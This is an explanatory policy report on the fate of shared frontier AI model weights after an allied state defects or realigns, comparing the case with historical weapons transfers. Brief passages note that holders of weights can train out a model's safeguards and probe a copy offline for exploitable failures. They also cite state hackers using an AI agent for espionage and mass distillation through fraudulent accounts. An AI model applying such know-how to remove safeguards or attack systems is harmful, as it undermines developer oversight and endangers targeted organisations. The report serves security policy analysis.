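# What happens to shared frontier AI model weights when alliances shift or partners defect

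## Model weights and the ways a partner state comes to hold them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, stored in files, that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at a given date. A government can share such a model with an ally by letting it keep a copy of the weights on the ally's machines. Suppose that a few years later an election or a coup brings in a government that sides with a rival power, and the supplier wants its copy back. The new government can return the server or sign a statement that its technicians have wiped the drives, but neither act would prove that there is no second copy elsewhere.

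As of December 2026, there is no public case of an alliance shifting or a partner defecting after frontier model weights were shared. But friendly governments already run commercial Google models on their own premises, and the terms of those arrangements would decide much of what happened after a break. The supplier state is the state whose companies or government provide the weights, and the partner state is the state that receives a copy or only the use of one.

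### What the holder of the weights has

A large language model contains billions of these numbers, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A company sets them by running a very large cluster of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers until the model performs well. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computing power. The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $41 million, on a cluster equal to roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That figure counts only the share of the hardware's cost that the training run used up. By contrast, the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that Google Cloud supplies for customers' own premises runs on one Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

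That server also gives a rough idea of how portable the weights are. Its eight chips have a combined memory of about 1.1 terabytes, and a model more or less has to fit in that memory to run at a useful speed, so the weights are probably smaller than that. Each of the server's larger drives holds 15.36 terabytes, enough for more than ten copies of a file that size.

Weights are distinct from an AI system's source code, training data and chips. The source code is the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, and it produces nonsense without them. The training data are the texts and images to which the company fitted the weights. Someone who has only the weights cannot recover most of that material or repeat the training. Chips are physical goods that age and that a supplier can count, and a country that ships one abroad has one fewer at home. Copying a weight file leaves the original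 in place, but the copy can't be used without chips to run it.

Holding weights is also different from using a model over a network, where the user sends requests to the provider's machines and gets answers back. The provider can log the requests, refuse some of them, swap in a different model or close the account. The user keeps the answers and may train another model on them (a practice called distillation), but never has the model itself. Someone with readable weights can run the model unobserved, retrain it for other purposes, and keep using it after the supplier objects.

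### Four arrangements

A supplier can share a model in several ways, and in each it matters who has the files, who has any keys needed to decrypt them, and who has the machines.

| Arrangement | Files | Keys | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from the supplier's territory | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier's, at home |
| Supplier-run hosting in the partner's territory | Supplier, on partner soil | Supplier | Supplier's, on partner soil |
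| Locked copy on the partner's premises | Partner, in encrypted form | Supplier, or hardware the supplier trusts | Usually the partner's |
| Unrestricted copy | Partner | Partner, if there are any | Partner's |

A supplier gives up the least with hosted access, because the partner's officials reach the model over a network and the supplier can end the arrangement by closing an account. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reported that OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI in November 2026, and that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with the company's help. This kind of access does not require OpenAI to hand over any files.

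A supplier can also put its own machines inside the partner's borders and keep running them. Commercial clouds do this routinely. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* product page lists regions including London, Frankfurt, Tokyo, Mumbai, Singapore and Sydney, so copies of the model's weights presumably sit in data centres in or near those cities. Google controls them day to day, but the host state could use its police and courts to seize the building. It would then have the hardware, encrypted disks, and some local staff who might or might not be able to unlock them.

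Governments often buy such services as "sovereign cloud". A local partner firm often operates the system, according to Breaking Defense (2025), but an expert commenting in RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) said NATO members have "little consensus" on what "sovereign" means. A sovereign cloud can still depend on American suppliers. Tucker (2026) reported in September, in *NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America*, that Amazon's cloud business had become the first to win approval to handle sensitive data for all alliance members.

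The clearest commercial example of a locked copy is the "connected" version of Google Distributed Cloud, a product line that runs Google's services in customers' own buildings. Under Google Cloud's procedure, the customer buys a server of an exact specification, installs it, and gives Google its identification numbers. A Google technician then visits to install the software. The weights run inside confidential virtual machines, which use processor features meant to keep even the server's owner from reading their contents. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* lists protecting model weights as one of the purposes. The server must stay connected to the internet so that Google can verify that it is running the approved software. If the connection fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down and stay down until it returns.

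So Google can shut down this copy remotely. Its description of the shutdown doesn't mention erasing anything, however, so the encrypted files presumably remain on the customer's drives. A partner that broke with the supplier would lose the working model but keep the encrypted files, and could spend as long as it liked trying to decrypt them.

A partner with an unrestricted copy can read, duplicate, alter and run the weights on any suitable hardware, and the supplier has only the partner's promises to limit how it uses them. Anyone can get the same access to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. No state has publicly given another an unrestricted copy of a closed frontier model.

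### What NATO and the UK have bought

The military contracts use a different, air-gapped version of Google's product, which has no connection to the internet or to Google. In November 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract to supply it to the NATO Communications and Information Agency. The Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, a NATO-Ukraine body in Bydgoszcz, Poland, will use the system on site for classified work. The parties did not disclose the contract's exact value (Computer Weekly, *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*). Two months earlier Google Cloud (2025) had announced a £400 million contract with the UK Ministry of Defence for the same platform. Australia followed in December with its own air-gapped Google cloud, and the Australian Department of Defence (2025) said it would keep the details confidential.

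In the NATO and British announcements, Google promises that the customer's data will stay on home territory and under the customer's direct control. It makes no comparable promise about the weights, and does not say who holds the keys to them or whether it could stop a model from running. The 30-minute shutdown cannot work at these sites as it does for connected customers, because the sites have no connection to Google to cut. After a break in relations, a copy in Bydgoszcz could be disabled only by something already inside the equipment or by people who can reach it.

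Who those people are seems to vary. For the British contract, Google said it would hire a dedicated UK team to manage the technology, which puts that installation somewhere between supplier-run hosting and a locked copy. Google also designs the hardware. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, says the air-gapped version runs on equipment that Google supplies, whereas connected customers use their own. The air-gapped product is authorised for US government work at the Secret and Top Secret levels, according to Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*.

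It is harder to establish which models are actually installed. Google named none in either announcement, and there appears to be no public confirmation since. The models available on the air-gapped product are public, however. Gemini became generally available on it in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). By the end of October 2026, the available models included Gemini 3.5 Flash and two families of open models, Gemma and Mistral, according to Lagonsin's *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (2026).

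Ordinary cloud customers had been able to use Gemini 3.5 Flash since 19 May, so its general release to air-gapped customers came about five months later. Google had already released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, along with a cybersecurity variant available only to governments (Constantin, 2026, *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments*). Flash models are also Google's faster, cheaper line rather than its largest. An up-to-date NATO or British installation would therefore probably hold a strong model that is at least one release behind. Neither contract is proof that an ally holds the best American weights, or even that it holds Gemini at all.

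Singapore is a better-documented case of a foreign government with Gemini on its premises. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean state bodies as early adopters: the defence ministry's Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, the government technology agency GovTech, and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which serves the police and other security services.

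### A proposal to share weights by treaty

These are all sales by a company. Belfield's paper proposes that governments do the sharing themselves, through a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". The United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies would pool money and chips to train frontier models. The plan is based on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies contribute money and receive a share of the technology while the United States keeps the leading role. The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security, and the US government would probably make the main decisions after consulting the others.

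Belfield gives two options for distributing the finished model. The central project could host it and give users in every member state access over a network, which he considers safer against theft and misuse. Or the project could send the weights to a licensed public or private body in each country, which would adapt the model to local needs and offer access to it there. He expects some members to want this, partly because running the model nearby is faster. Inspectors, perhaps from a new international agency, would watch the licensed bodies for copying and for retraining that would give the model dangerous abilities.

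Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships low-enriched fuel to power stations under inspection. The comparison makes the plan look somewhat safer than it is. Inspectors can weigh fuel and notice when some is missing, and the reactor uses up what it receives, but a licensed body that secretly copied its weights would still have the full original to show inspectors. Belfield also notes that allies could always withdraw from the partnership, which he treats as one source of their influence within it. A state that withdrew would lose the model under the network option, but under the licensed-body option it would already have the weights in its own territory when it left.

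### Five kinds of break

A realignment is a lasting change in a state's alliances, whether through revolution, election, war or policy. It is the hardest case for a supplier because the partner state as a whole can then use its engineers, its laws and its physical possession of the site to keep its copy of the weights.

A partner defects when it breaches the terms of sharing, which it can do without changing sides. An ally might retrain the model for a use the agreement forbids, or run it at sites the agreement does not cover. The supplier may well find out and still do little, because it wants the ally's bases, intelligence or chip factories.

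Onward transfer means passing the weights, or related know-how, to a third party. Export lawyers call it re-export when it crosses a border. A partner can stay friendly while a copy ends up with a rival, so a supplier that monitors only its partner's loyalty will miss the transfer.

Weights can be stolen from a partner's site even if the partner's government is loyal. Belfield uses a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from Security Level 1 to 5, with the top two levels for defences against determined states. When he wrote in 2024, no AI company had reached even Level 3, the standard for stopping criminal gangs and insiders. Each partner site with a copy is another place to defend, and a thief will choose the weakest.

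The supplier can also betray its partner. European governments experienced a mild form of this in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that finds and exploits security flaws better than most human specialists. At first, only a few countries, including the UK, could evaluate it. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the US government then alternated between imposing export controls, including a directive in June, and widening access for allies. The Manhattan Project is an older precedent. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to it, but that the United States denied them the bomb after the war.

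A partner that fears this kind of break has good reason to ask for more than hosted access, which the supplier can cut off at any time. An unrestricted copy of the weights would secure the partner's access to that version of the model. But if the partner changed sides, the supplier would have no technical means of stopping the model.

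## What a former partner can do with a copy

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A state running an unrestricted copy on its own machines would have kept using it, and could still do so after breaking with the supplier.

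There is no public case of this to study, so the best stand-in for a shared frontier model is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It was close to the frontier at the time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks it above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second only to Claude Fable 5 on another. Because anyone can download it, engineers outside Moonshot have published measurements of what it takes to run.

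### Why nobody can recall a copy

If a former partner returns the server or wipes its drives, even while the supplier's technicians watch, it loses access only to the copies on those drives. Copying a file doesn't change it, so the supplier can't tell from the returned original how many copies someone made. The server may have logged who read the file, but the partner ran the server and could have edited the logs.

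Copies are also exact and easy to make. Kimi K3's published file is about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive and takes about 21 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line. The cloud company Lambda's installation instructions for the model include a program that checks all 96 pieces of the download before the server starts. A technician making an unauthorised copy could run the same kind of check to confirm it was complete.

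Inspectors could prove that a second copy exists by finding one. To prove that none exists, they would have to examine every drive in the country, plus any that the government keeps in embassies or with friends abroad. Even that search could fail, because a well-encrypted file looks like random data to anyone without the key, and its owner can split it across many disks. A certificate of deletion is therefore only as good as the government that signs it. (Duplicating a locked copy is less useful, since the duplicate is encrypted too.)

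Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at other chokepoints. Giving weights to a single state is not quite as bad as publishing them, because the state may want to keep them to itself, but the supplier cannot check whether it does. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, warned that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could badly weaken a government's ability to respond, and concluded that protections must be in place before the model is.

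### The chips needed to run it

Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, which all have to fit in the chips' memory. They take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has 1.54 terabytes of memory, so in theory the 4-bit version barely fits on one server and the 8-bit version needs two.

In practice the 4-bit version doesn't fit either. Moonshot keeps some parts of the model in a more precise format, and the 4-bit numbers need scaling factors that also take up space. The chipmaker AMD (2026) put the released file at 1,561 gigabytes, about 25 more than that server holds. Splitting the model over eight chips also means storing some parts on every chip, which brings the load to about 205 gigabytes per chip. One very long request, of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), needs roughly another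 15. AMD's 288-gigabyte chips have room for all of this.

The table shows how many eight-chip servers are needed to hold the weights alone. Google specifies a server with H200 chips for running Gemini 2.5 Flash on customers' premises.

| Version of Kimi K3 | Size | H200 chips (1.1 TB per server) | 192 GB chips (1.54 TB) | 288 GB chips (2.3 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, simple arithmetic | 1.4 TB | 2 | 1 | 1 |
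| 4-bit, as released | 1.56 TB | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8-bit, simple arithmetic | 2.8 TB | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The cloud vendor Spheron says Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, but Spheron has run the model's successor, which is the same size, on a single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. So a near-frontier model needs at least one modern server or two older ones, which almost any state could obtain.

### How many users the chips can serve

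Serving many people is harder. In Lambda's test, two servers with a total of sixteen Nvidia B200 chips handled 32 requests at once and produced a combined 298 tokens a second, or about nine per user. A person can read along at that speed, but it is slow for an AI agent that has to work through a large codebase.

It was also expensive. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* lists a retail rent of $2.60 per chip per hour, so the sixteen chips cost about $42 an hour. Moonshot would have charged about $29 for the same hour's work, at its prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Lambda was using pre-release software and random text, so this is close to a worst case. But a former partner setting up an unfamiliar model without help might face similar costs at first.

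Better software and newer chips improve the figures a lot. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, with measurements from August 2026, reports 6,083 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 50 a second, at about $0.10 per million tokens. The throughput and cost figures count input as well as output, so one chip can't serve the more than a hundred users that dividing 6,083 by 50 would suggest. The test replays sessions of coding agents, which reread the same material at every turn, and the server takes most of that material from a cache instead of recomputing it.

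SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* puts the number of sessions that can run at once on B300 hardware at about nine, with each receiving 57 tokens a second. That figure appears to be for one eight-chip server. If so, an agent running one session costs about $2 an hour at $2.26 per chip-hour, which is SemiAnalysis' estimate for a large cloud company that owns its chips. A thousand agents working around the clock would need roughly 890 chips and $18 million a year, and ten thousand would need ten times as much of both. Slowing each agent from 50 to 30 tokens a second wouldn't help much, because it raises each chip's total output by only 29 per cent.

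Even Moonshot, which had the weights, engineers and software for K3, ran short of chips. Within 48 hours of the model's launch, demand had pushed the company's computing cluster close to its maximum, and it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026).

How much this constrains a former partner depends on what it wants the model for. Giving every civil servant an assistant takes a great many chips, but breaking into networks may take fewer. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a leading model's full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65. An intelligence agency with a few servers could make many such attempts.

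For that purpose, a closed model would have been considerably more useful to the partner in mid-2026 than any model it could download. Woodward and Rogoyski also report a joint British and American assessment of K3's hacking ability, published that July. In tests on 41 recent flaws in a browser component, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty flaws on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged step 28.5, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

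The assessors had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the comparison isn't with those models as customers get them. It is still the right comparison for a former partner, because filters that run on the supplier's service aren't included in a copy of the weights.

Inspectors might notice large-scale use, because thousands of chips need a big building and a lot of electricity, but they would have little chance of noticing one server among many.

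### What the partner no longer gets

After the break, the partner has only the version it received, while the supplier goes on to release better ones. The partner also lacks the data, code and accumulated knowledge of what works that produced the weights, and it can no longer consult the engineers who built the model.

To work as an agent, a model needs a harness, a program that lets it open files, run commands and keep track of a long task. A former partner that lost the supplier's harness could probably find or write another. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives results for the same model in different harnesses. On one coding benchmark, the model scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 with a simple public one. On one of Moonshot's own benchmarks, it did slightly better with Anthropic's harness than with Moonshot's.

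Serving software could be harder to replace. Volunteers and chipmakers maintain free programs that run K3, and AMD published a working setup on the day the weights came out. But Lambda warns that the chips in B200 servers will lock up at the first exchange between machines unless the operator sets certain options. Nobody publishes such advice for a closed model. A partner that was running the model before the break would have a working installation but could have difficulty moving it to different chips.

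A former partner might eventually have to replace its chips, since chips fail and newer ones are far more efficient. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* comparison, running K3 on H200s costs $4.85 per million tokens, serving about one session at a time. On Nvidia's newer GB300 systems it costs between $0.05 and $0.22. A partner that could only use H200s would therefore pay at least 22 times as much for the same work. It could look for another maker's chips, but SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* puts AMD's MI355X at 1,622 tokens a second, about a quarter of the rate of Nvidia's B300. Some proposals would make chips stop working unless the supplier renews a licence.

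On the day of the break, a former partner would already have the components needed to use the model weights, and would lose them gradually. An article in Lawfare on China's AI exports calls open weights "useless" without these far more expensive components, which is fair for a country starting from nothing.

### Retraining the copy

The partner can also improve its copy. The clearest evidence comes from Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool. To make its Composer 2 model, Cursor further trained the published weights of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters, without Moonshot's pipeline. Cursor first trained the model on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results.

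Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers, up from 36.0 for the original model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On a third benchmark, Cursor measured a gain from 65.1 to 73.7, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for the original model with its own setup, which would leave almost no gain. The improvement was largest on the tasks most like those Cursor trained for.

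Two months later Cursor built a stronger model, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. It matched Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on coding benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it also came third in a ranking of coding agents by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. So a capable organisation can keep a fixed set of weights competitive for a while, at least in one line of work.

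But the partner needs to be very capable. Cursor trained on Nvidia B300s, wrote its own low-level chip code and spread the main training job over data centres in three regions. Its practice environments ran on clusters that can each manage hundreds of thousands of virtual computers. The Decoder reports that, according to Cursor, 85 per cent of the compute budget for Composer 2.5 went on the additional training. If the remaining 15 per cent is what Moonshot used to train the original weights, having those weights saved Cursor only about a seventh of the computing. A partner with a copy and a few servers could make small adjustments for its own language, documents or equipment, but it could not repeat what Cursor did.

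Russia may be the closest existing example of a military in this position, although it downloaded its models rather than receiving them from an ally. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports a February 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, which found Russian military developers adapting Chinese open-weight models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, for use in Ukraine. The developers run the models on systems cut off from the internet, for tasks such as processing intelligence and analysing reconnaissance. Sanctions have kept Russia from developing frontier models of its own.

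Whoever holds the weights can also train out the developer's built-in safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts this, though it argues for such safeguards.

### Distilling it into another model

A partner short of chips might prefer a smaller model that behaves like the large one. It could make one by distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the copy, called the "teacher". Having the weights makes this easier. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A hosted service usually shows users only the text, but someone with the weights can read all the probabilities and train the student to match them. They can also use the teacher to score the student's own answers token by token.

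A former partner could distil the model from its own copy without the supplier seeing, and could generate as many exchanges as its chips allowed. Labs that distil through hosted access have to hide it. According to LawAI, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

A former partner shouldn't expect a small student model to match its large teacher in every respect. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which, with the student's size and training data held fixed, improving the teacher improved the student up to a point and then made it worse. The reason isn't settled, but *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) hypothesizes that the student lacks the capacity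 to absorb what the teacher knows.

Distilling the old copy also can't give the partner what the supplier's later versions have learned. The partner would need outputs from a newer model, so it would again have to open accounts with a provider. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a lab catch up and gives it no real chance of overtaking. Sources disagree on how much it helps. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* presents it as a way for foreign labs to close the lead that export controls are meant to protect. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* agrees that it can help labs catch up faster, but judges the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described to be very mixed.

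A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, and gave the hacking ability of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an example. Both could be right, because a lab that distils a model and also does strong training of its own may outperform the original in some areas, partly through its own work. A former partner without such a lab would probably end up with a weaker model than the original, as the memorandum describes.

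### Passing it on

The former partner might trade the weights to a rival power for chips, money or protection, and it would still have its own copy. The rival may get more out of the model than the partner does. A state with a few hundred chips can serve a few hundred agents, while a rival with a few hundred thousand chips could use the same model on a national scale. If the rival also trains frontier models, it could train them on the copy's outputs, with access to every output probability.

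Later improvements would be easy to pass on too. While training Composer 2, Cursor had to keep sending updated weights to machines in the US and Europe. It sent only the changes since the last update, which compressed to a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model. A partner that kept retraining its copy could send updates to an ally in the same way.

A former partner has a reason not to share its copy. The model is worth more to it if other governments don't have it, and any recipient could pass the file on again. The supplier can hope that the former partner will therefore keep the file to itself, but it would be relying on the judgement of a government that had just broken with it.

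### What the supplier loses

With hosted access, a supplier can at least watch for misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic could investigate because the model ran on its own service. If the group had used a private copy, some victims might have noticed the intrusions, but Anthropic would have had no record of them.

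An adversary can also use the copy to practise attacks on the supplier's own systems. It can try as many inputs as it likes, examine the model's internal calculations, and note what makes the model fail, without the supplier seeing any of this. Moonshot, for instance, warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when its instructions are ambiguous. An adversary with the weights of an American military assistant could work out which ambiguous instructions cause which mistakes.

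It is hard to say how well such findings would carry over. The supplier may have moved to a newer version, and a hosted service may have outside filters that the adversary has never seen. But a company's successive models often share training data and methods, so some weaknesses probably survive. The danger is greatest where the supplier's own forces still run the same version, which is quite likely on air-gapped systems because new versions can reach them months late.

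The cautious response would be to treat the shared version as compromised and replace it wherever it matters, which could take months on classified networks. But the supplier still has the same weights, so it can look for weaknesses in the model its former partner is running, at least until the partner retrains it.

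## Weapons and weapons knowledge after partners changed sides

After Iran's revolution in 1979, a hostile government held the Phoenix, the most advanced American air-to-air missile, which the United States had shared with Iran. US officials assumed that Soviet agents could examine it. In 1979 and 1980 they modified the US Navy's own Phoenixes to make whatever the Soviets learned less useful, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Assumes Soviets Saw Diverted Missile Hardware*.

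Suppliers have lost control of shared weapons, or of the knowledge needed to build them, in at least five other well-known cases since 1945. These cases are famous because something went wrong. In most arms transfers, the buyer is still friendly when it scraps the equipment, and hardly anyone writes about it. So the cases can show what follows a break between partners but not how often one happens, and they probably make the average break look more damaging than it is.

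| Partner and what it held | Break | Supplier's response | How long it was useful | Who else got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran: 79 F-14s, 284 Phoenix missiles | Revolution, 1979 | Buy-back talks, then an embargo | Missiles about 9 years, aircraft about 47 | Possibly the Soviet Union |
| Egypt: Soviet aircraft, including about 20 MiG-23s | Turn to Washington, 1972–76 | Cut off spare parts | MiG-21s for decades, MiG-23s hardly at all | United States, China |
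| South Vietnam: about 877 US-built aircraft | Conquest by the North, 1975 | Recovered aircraft that pilots flew out | Into the 1980s | Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia |
| Afghan fighters: 2,000 to 2,500 Stinger missiles | Soviet withdrawal, 1989 | Offered cash for them | Uncertain | Iran, Soviet Union |
| China: nuclear and missile plant, data and training | Soviet refusal and recall of experts, 1959–60 | Stopped all help | Indefinitely | Pakistan and Libya, for a later Chinese design |
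| Britain: wartime bomb knowledge | US McMahon Act, 1946 | Stopped sharing until the 1950s | Indefinitely | Soviet Union, through a spy |

### Iran's F-14s

The Shah of Iran persuaded President Nixon in 1972 to sell him the F-14, the US Navy's newest fighter. According to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*, Iran ordered 30 F-14s and 424 Phoenix missiles in January 1974, and later raised the order to 80 aircraft and 714 missiles, with ten years of spare parts and replacement engines. By the time of the revolution, 79 of the aircraft had arrived, but only 284 of the missiles had.

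The United States passed up several chances to get the F-14s out of Iran in 1979. Iddon recounts in *The Saudi F-14* that the Pentagon turned down a Saudi suggestion to buy the whole fleet, and that the Carter administration, which feared alarming Israel, turned down an offer from President Sadat of Egypt to house any advanced weapons that left Iran. In March the new Iranian government offered to sell back all the F-14s and their missiles, which it thought too expensive to keep. The Americans refused to pay what the Shah had paid, wanted inspectors to value the jets first, and suggested that Iran might trade them for spare parts for its older F-4 fighters and its airliners. The two sides had not reached an agreement when students seized the US embassy in November.

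Officials had few other options. One told a newspaper in January that destroying or stealing the aircraft would probably make the new government permanently anti-Western. So Washington had its best chance to recover the fleet when it least wanted to provoke Iran. A supplier that could disable a partner's AI model would face much the same choice in the first months after a coup or an election.

American technicians were already leaving Iran. A US-Iranian memorandum of 3 February 1979 (United Nations, 1980) cut the number of contractors working on Iran's American weapons and allowed only 60 people for the F-14 and its Phoenix missile. The CIA's *Iran*, an assessment of the air force after the revolution, estimated that flying had fallen to perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of its earlier level. The F-14 had fewer and less experienced crews and technicians than the F-4 and F-5, which Iran had flown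 for more than ten years. In November 1979 the CIA's *Status of Iranian Armed Forces* (1979) still listed 77 F-14s, but described an air force in decline because of poor discipline and maintenance.

The new government worsened the shortage of skilled people by purging more than a third of the Shah's 400 fully qualified fighter pilots, according to the CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984). When Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iran brought some F-14 pilots back to train new ones. Ground crew sabotaged several F-14s badly enough to force emergency landings, and the CIA thought technicians' resentment of the better-treated pilots caused much of the sabotage. At Shiraz, the main F-14 base, the clerics seem to have interfered less with flying, perhaps because the air force had convinced them that a mistake there would have serious consequences.

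The CIA estimated that about 30 of Iran's 76 F-14s were operational at the start of the war with Iraq. By July 1984 Iran had lost six in the fighting, but only about 15 of the remaining 70 still worked. The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984) used overhead images to count aircraft and found 14 to 20 working F-14s at the end of 1983. CIA analysts couldn't explain a slight rise in Iran's total number of working aircraft in the second half of that year. They guessed that Iran had become better at stripping parts from derelict aircraft or was flying aircraft with some systems broken.

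Other estimates are somewhat higher. Military analysts cited by the Los Angeles Times in 1985 estimated that about 20 F-14s could fly, and blamed a shortage of pilots, maintenance problems and a lack of parts. Farzin Nadimi, an Iran specialist, says in Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026) that Iran kept 20 to 30 working during the war. The aircraft's usefulness is disputed, according to Air & Space's *Persian Cats*. The CIA judged that Iran's air force had never been a significant factor in the war. The aviation historian Tom Cooper credits the F-14s with at least 50 victories in the war's first six months, and Iran claims at least 160 over the whole war, 55 of them confirmed. The two views are partly compatible, because the CIA was mostly assessing whether Iran could attack, while the F-14s flew long defensive patrols.

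Iran's supply of working Phoenix missiles shrank faster. In 1984 it had about 100 Phoenixes left, few of which worked, and its technicians could not repair the faulty guidance equipment. Nadimi told Michigan Public that Iran fired almost all of its Phoenixes during the war.

Iran then spent decades looking for parts. In 1985 US authorities arrested eight people over parts stolen from American stockpiles, including the stores of the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The ring had shipped more than 60 cartons to Iran, according to an affidavit quoted in the Los Angeles Times. The thefts again raised the question of whether the Phoenix missile had been compromised, since the stolen components might have shown the Soviets how the Americans had modified it.

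The Pentagon was also a source of F-14 parts. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Sales of Sensitive Military Property to the Public* (2007) that the department's surplus website had sold about 1,400 parts usable on the F-14 in February 2007 because nobody had updated an automated list of restricted items. Some buyers later denied receiving them. By then the US Navy had retired its F-14s, and the Pentagon was having them shredded to keep the components from Iran. A US customs official said in The New York Sun's *Iran Obtains Sensitive American Military Equipment in Pentagon Sale* that Iran could make only about 15 per cent of the parts itself.

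Even so, Cooper believes about ten F-14s were still operational when war began in 2026, 47 years after the revolution. Satellite images from March show at least eight destroyed at Isfahan after Israeli airstrikes, though Cooper says some were wooden decoys. A retired American F-14 officer told Michigan Public that the F-14 would have no chance against modern fighters.

It is less clear whether the Soviet Union ever obtained an F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Get U.S. Fighters* relayed a report in Jane's Defence Weekly, by the Soviet affairs specialist Yossef Bodansky, that Iran had let F-14s go to the Soviet Union for tests. This is somewhat surprising, because revolutionary Iran distrusted Moscow. But whether or not the transfer happened, the United States had by then suffered much of the harm it would have caused, because it modified its missiles on the assumption that the Soviets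 had access.

### Soviet aircraft from Egypt

Egypt was the Soviet Union's most important Arab customer until July 1972, when Sadat sent most of the Soviet military advisers home. Soviet arms still reached Egypt for the 1973 war with Israel. Sadat then turned to Washington, and in March 1976 he cancelled Egypt's friendship treaty with Moscow.

The Soviet Union stopped supplying Egypt with spare parts and kept India, which built MiG-21s under licence, from supplying them. Egypt turned to China, which had also broken with Moscow and made engines and parts for its own versions of Soviet fighters. With Chinese parts and later some Western electronics, Egypt kept its MiG-21s flying for decades.

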